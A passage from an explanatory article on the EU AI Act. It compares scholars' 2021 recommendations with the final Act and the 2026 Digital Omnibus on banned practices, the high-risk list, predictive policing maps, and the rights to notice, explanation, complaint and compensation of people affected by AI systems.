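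The legislators moved closer to the response's position on biometric categorisation. Smuha and colleagues could hardly imagine a legitimate reason for police to sort a crowd by race or gender, since the police would not be looking for a specific person. The final ban covers both public and private users, but only systems that infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act classes sorting by sex or age as high-risk instead. An awkwardly worded exception for labelling biometric data and for "categorizing" it in law enforcement leaves some doubt about how far the ban applies to the police.

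### Adding new bans

Smuha and colleagues thought it was too early to make the list of bans permanent, because people often recognise a harmful use only once someone has tried it. They wanted the Commission to be able to add bans itself, after public consultation, since a new regulation could take years. The final Act requires the Commission to review the list every year, but the Commission can only propose legislation to change it.

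The Commission completed its first review in May 2026. It analysed 3,791 reported AI incidents and received 547 responses to a public consultation. Slightly more than a tenth of the responses proposed new bans, and most member states that took part saw no need for any. However, the Commission found a gap for AI that makes sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. The manipulation bans do not cover these systems because the systems do not manipulate the victim into doing anything.

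The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) closed the gap within weeks by adding two bans. One covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaches the bans if its system is intended to produce such content. It also breaches them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the content without major technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Users breach the bans by using a system to produce such content. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

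This was much faster than the scholars had feared, but the legislators were already negotiating a bill. Even so, in comments to the Council of the European Union, Finland objected that adding bans would reduce predictability and delay the bill, while Ireland supported the addition. There is also a constitutional argument for leaving bans to the legislators, because the EU Treaties let them delegate only "non-essential" changes to the Commission, and outlawing a whole use of AI is arguably essential.

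### The high-risk list

The Commission has more power over Annex III. The final Act lets it remove uses, which the proposal did not. It can also add uses that are at least as risky as those already listed, but only within the eight existing areas. Smuha and colleagues gave the example of high-frequency trading algorithms, which can destabilise markets but fall outside all eight. Therapy chatbots are a newer example. The Commission found that most of them match no listed use, and it probably could not add them without new legislation because no area covers consumer mental health. The Commission must review the areas by August 2028.

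The scholars also wanted to add general risk criteria to the list, as in the GDPR, which requires an impact assessment whenever data processing is likely to pose a high risk. They warned in 2021 that providers would find "creative ways" to argue that their systems fell outside narrowly worded categories.

Article 6(3) gives providers an official way to do so. A provider may declare that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

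- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the matter properly
- prepares for an assessment

Software that puts CVs into a standard format could be exempt from high-risk classification, but software that ranks the applicants could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasoning and register the system before selling it, but does not need approval. An authority can check the classification afterwards and fine a provider that misclassified a system to evade the rules. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration duty but reduced the information required. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on classification, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital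 Omnibus*.

The argument for listing high-risk systems is legal certainty, which Smuha and colleagues considered an understandable aim. A small company can check whether its product appears in Annex III, whereas a general test would require every software company to assess its own risks. If companies applied that test themselves, they would also gain more of the discretion that Smuha and colleagues criticised elsewhere. Article 6(3) of the final Act removes some of the list's certainty, because a listed system's status now depends on whether its risk is "significant". This adds some of the vagueness of a general test without covering any additional systems.

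### Example: a police map of likely crime areas

Suppose a company sells software that shows police a map of the streets where it predicts burglaries next week. The software learns from past crime reports and uses no data about named people.

Under the proposal, the map was not high-risk, because Annex III covered only police systems that dealt with "natural persons". The company would not have had to carry out risk management or a conformity assessment.

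Smuha and colleagues wanted maps that predict where crime will occur added to the Act's list of high-risk AI systems. When police patrol a street more often, they record more offences there, and the new records make the street look even more dangerous. Because neighbourhoods often differ by race and income, the maps can reproduce old discrimination without using any personal data. Smuha and colleagues compared them to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that targeted entire neighbourhoods. Under their recommendations, the company providing such a map would have had to test its data for this bias and justify the interference with residents' rights, and an independent body might have checked the system before police used it. The broader scope they proposed for the Act would also have covered simpler maps that rank streets by a fixed formula, which the final definition of AI probably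 excludes.

The final Act treats the predictive map much as the proposal did. The Commission's guidelines confirm that predictions about places generally fall outside the ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and Annex III still refers only to systems concerning people. The Act gives the company and the police only the general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI.

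If the police used a street's colour on a crime map to help calculate a risk score for someone who lives there, the system would be high-risk because the score concerns a person. It would be banned if the score rested solely on profiling. A resident whom officers stop because the street is red gets no such protection, even if the stop is just as intrusive. Policing is already one of Annex III's eight areas, so the Commission could add crime maps to the annex without new legislation if it judged them as risky as the listed uses, but it proposed no additions in its 2026 review.

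## What can a person affected by an AI system do under the Act?

Under the Commission's proposal, a person affected by an AI system could do almost nothing. Smuha and colleagues found that the proposal placed duties on providers and deployers but gave no rights to "ordinary people", meaning those on whom the systems are used. The final Act requires some deployers to tell people that they are using AI, lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions, and lets anyone complain to a public authority. It does not create a right to sue or receive compensation.

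The scholars contrasted the proposal with the GDPR, which lets people obtain a copy of their personal data and correct mistakes in it. People can also complain to a data protection authority, which must investigate as far as appropriate and report back, and they can go to court. The Law Enforcement Directive gives people similar rights to complain about the police and take them to court. The scholars argued that if the Commission thought data protection law was enough, it had to explain why using an AI system amounts to the same thing as processing data.

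Suppose a city refuses a woman income support. Software estimated from her records that she lives with a partner whose income disqualifies her, and an official accepted the estimate. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the software is high-risk. The steps below assume that all the Act's rules apply, though some do not yet.

### Finding out that AI was used

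The proposal would not have required the city to disclose the software, because it required notice only for chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes. Smuha and colleagues wanted people to have an explicit right to be told about these systems. They also warned that notice alone does not protect people, and that those who know an intrusive system is watching them may feel more intimidated.

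Article 26(11) of the final Act requires deployers to inform people if an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. The city must therefore tell the woman, even though an official took the final decision. According to the recitals, the notice should describe the system's purpose and the type of decisions involved, and mention the right to an explanation. The article requires none of these details and sets no deadline. Police follow the Law Enforcement Directive instead, which lets national law delay or withhold such information to protect an investigation.

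Article 50 keeps the separate duties for chatbots and similar systems. If the woman had asked the city's chatbot about her application, it would have had to be clear to her that she was talking to a machine.

### Looking up the system

Providers must give deployers instructions that cover a system's accuracy and its foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. Smuha and colleagues wanted people affected by a system to be able to request the same information from the deployer or the provider. The final Act does not give them this right, but they may find some of the information in the EU database of high-risk systems.

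The proposal already made this database public and required it to include the instructions, except for policing and migration systems. But only providers had to register, so the woman could have found the product without learning that her city used it. The scholars also wanted entries to cover a system's limitations, its underlying assumptions and, where relevant, its training data.

The final Act requires public authorities to register their use of Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), authorities may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. The entries briefly describe the system's inputs and logic and summarise the authority's impact assessments. The woman could therefore read what risks the city had identified before it started using the software. Private deployers do not have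 to register, so someone rejected by a private employer could not look up this information.

The final Act gives the public less information than the proposal did about AI systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control. Providers and authorities register these systems in a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Smuha, Yeung and colleagues had given the example of a person harmed by a system for detecting irregular migration, who would have learned little from the proposal's short public entry and cannot see any entry under the final Act.

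The Digital Omnibus of 2026 also shortened the entries for listed systems that providers claim are not high-risk. Providers must still name the exemption they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. Authorities can ask for the full reasoning, but the public cannot.

### Asking for an explanation

The proposal contained no right to an explanation. Smuha and colleagues wanted people to learn how a system had produced its output, how this might interfere with their rights, and what they could do about it. Article 86 of the final Act meets part of this demand. The European Commission's *Article 86*, an online edition of the current text, shows that four conditions apply:

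- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right, and no exception in EU or national law applies.

The woman would probably qualify, so the city would have to explain the software's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If it told her that the software had inferred from a shared address that she had a partner, she could show that the other resident is her lodger. The city would not have to say how often the software makes this mistake or why it needed the software.

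The first condition is open to dispute. The article applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, but a recital refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. A city could argue that its official weighed the estimate against other evidence, so the decision was not based mainly on the software. Recitals cannot override an article, but they influence how courts read it. If courts follow the recital's narrower wording, some people will learn that AI helped decide their case but have no right to an explanation.

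Enforcement is another weak point, as *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, argued. Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply and is not on the Act's list of provisions that carry fixed maximum fines. Penalties therefore depend on national law, and each country decides whether and how far public authorities can be fined. Some preparation has begun in Austria, where the Ministry of Social Affairs' manual on the new right, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), includes an information sheet for consumers.

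### Complaining to an authority

The proposal left national authorities free to accept complaints but did not require them to. Smuha and colleagues feared that protection would vary from country to country. They recommended a mandatory complaints procedure like the GDPR's, partly because complaints would help authorities find harmful systems.

Article 85 now allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act to complain to the market surveillance authority. This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect because, as Steptoe pointed out, complainants need no particular interest in the case. An anti-poverty charity could therefore complain about the city's software without first finding someone the software had harmed.

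A market surveillance authority has much less of a duty to respond to a complaint under the Act than a data protection authority has under the GDPR. It must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. The Act does not require it to investigate a particular complaint or tell the person who made it what it decided. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a duty to report the outcome and a right to go to court if the authority did not respond within three months, but negotiators dropped both.

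Even a successful complaint may not help a person who was refused a benefit. Under the Act, the authority can order changes to the software or take it off the market, but cannot award the benefit.

The Omnibus makes it harder to know where to complain. It gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the city's software is such a system, the AI Office supervises the provider while the national authority supervises the city. The AI Office may act on a complaint but does not have to. If a national authority asks it to take up a case, it must say within four months whether it will, but no such deadline applies when an individual complains.

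### Going to court

The woman can appeal against the refusal under national welfare law, as she could have without the Act. Smuha and colleagues also wanted to give her a right not to be subjected to banned or non-compliant systems, and a right of redress if she was. With these rights, if the provider had skipped the required checks for bias, it would have broken a duty to her as well as to the regulator.

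The final Act contains neither right. A court might still let a person affected by an AI system rely on the Act, because EU regulations apply directly in national law. In *Muñoz* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice held that a fruit trader could sue a competitor for breaching EU quality standards, although public inspectors also enforced them. No court has yet decided whether the same reasoning applies to people affected by high-risk AI.

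The Act also brought its rules under the EU's law on representative actions, which allows approved organisations to sue businesses on behalf of groups of consumers. This could help borrowers whom a bank's AI system had treated unlawfully, but not the woman, because a welfare office is not a business selling to consumers.

### Claiming compensation

The proposal provided for fines and product withdrawals but not for compensation. Smuha and colleagues knew the Commission was preparing separate liability rules and hoped these would fill the gap. They regretted that the proposal and the liability rules had not appeared together, because this made it hard to judge how well the law would protect people overall.

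The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have allowed courts to order companies and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. An affected person would still have needed a claim under national law, but the claim would have been easier to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

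The new Product Liability Directive became law and is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. Its rules on disclosure and presumptions resemble those in the abandoned AI Liability Directive. But it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its recitals state that purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not by themselves create liability under it.

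The woman could not recover her lost income support under this directive because it does not cover purely financial losses. She also could not use it against the city for the way it used the software, because the rules target manufacturers and others in the supply chain. The directive leaves out the harms that Annex III systems are most likely to cause when they rank job applicants or assess benefit claims.

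### The twelve recommendations

The legislators adopted two of the twelve recommendations on these subjects, adopted seven in part and left out three.

| Recommendation | Final Act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Require information on how a system may harm people and how it performs in real conditions | Article 13 covers foreseeable risks and helps deployers explain outputs, but requires no specific statement on field conditions | Adopted in part |
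| Extend providers' information duties to affected people | Article 13 still addresses the information to deployers | Not adopted |
| Give people a right to be told about chatbots, emotion recognition and similar systems | Articles 26 and 50 impose duties to inform, without an explicit right | Adopted in part |
| Let people request the information that deployers receive | Article 86 offers only an explanation of certain decisions | Adopted in part |
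| Put more information in the public database | Articles 49 and 71 add public authorities' uses but close the section on police and migration | Adopted in part |
| Create a complaints mechanism | Article 85 lets anyone complain | Adopted |
| Set procedural limits on authorities to protect companies | Articles 74 and 78 restrict access to source code and protect trade secrets | Adopted |
| Give authorities enough money and staff, and common guidance | Article 70 requires adequate resources but provides no funding; Article 96 requires guidelines | Adopted in part |
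| Clarify the relation to GDPR rights and justify any reliance on them | Articles 2 and 86 preserve those rights, but the Act does not justify relying on them | Adopted in part |
| Create a right not to be subjected to banned or non-compliant systems | The Act contains no such right | Not adopted |
| Create an explicit right of redress | The Act contains no such right, and the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive | Not adopted |
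| Let the public take part in changing Annex III | Article 112 calls for a "participative" method of review but gives no right to take part | Adopted in part |

The recommendation on complaints counts as adopted because the scholars asked only for a mechanism, although they had the stronger GDPR model in mind. The other recommendation that the legislators adopted protects companies, and the Omnibus has since extended those protections. A company that faces a decision by the AI Office can see the preliminary findings and has a right of access to the file, while the person who complained has neither right.

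The proposal would have required the Commission to consult experts before changing Annex III, the list of high-risk uses of AI. Smuha and colleagues replied that consulting experts could not replace consulting the public, because deciding which risks are acceptable is a question of values. The Commission consulted the public for its 2026 review, but nobody has a right to be heard before it changes the list.

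### Do other laws already provide remedies?

The legislators responded to the demand for redress in Recital 170 of the Act, which states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people harmed by AI systems.

Data protection law supports this reply better than it did in 2021. The GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which seemed to exclude cases where an official signs off. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it ruled that a customer refused a mobile phone contract was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit assessment had used their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The woman could use both judgments against the city. The GDPR also allows compensation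 for harm caused by a breach of its rules.

People can also use EU equality law, which bans racial discrimination in social protection. Once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must disprove it. There is precedent for challenging a whole system. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch authorities from using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law authorising it violated the right to private life.

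These laws still leave gaps. The GDPR governs personal data, so it may not help if the provider tested the software badly or the city failed to train its officials. The main EU directive on discrimination by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation covers only employment. Discrimination is also hard to show because a single claimant rarely knows how the software treated other people, and campaign groups, rather than one affected person, led the SyRI case. The legislators were reasonably concerned about duplicating existing remedies, but they could have limited a new right to breaches that those remedies do not cover, an approach Article 86 already takes.

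### The position in December 2026

Most of an affected person's rights under the Act are not yet of practical use. Articles 85 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, as have the articles on the database and on bodies that protect fundamental rights. But the rules that define high-risk systems, and the duty to tell people about them, start only on 2 December 2027. Until then, it is doubtful whether anyone can demand an explanation under Article 86. People can already complain about banned practices or a breach of Article 50.

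Some countries were not ready to receive complaints. Member states should have named their authorities by August 2025, but the delays that helped prompt the Omnibus continued into 2026. The Danish news report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reported that Denmark still had no designated national supervisor and no route for complaints days after the transparency rules took effect in August 2026. Smuha and colleagues had warned in 2021 that underfunded authorities had already weakened the GDPR.

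By early December, there was no known court case on Article 86 and no known outcome of a complaint under Article 85. The AI Office moved faster on a different subject, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

An equality body may be the woman's best source of help, because Article 77 lets such bodies obtain documents that she cannot see. The Omnibus rerouted their requests through the market surveillance authority. It also extended this power beyond Annex III systems and left intact any right under other laws to question companies directly.

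If the city's software is in use before December 2027, she may have to wait until August 2030, the later deadline for older public-sector systems.
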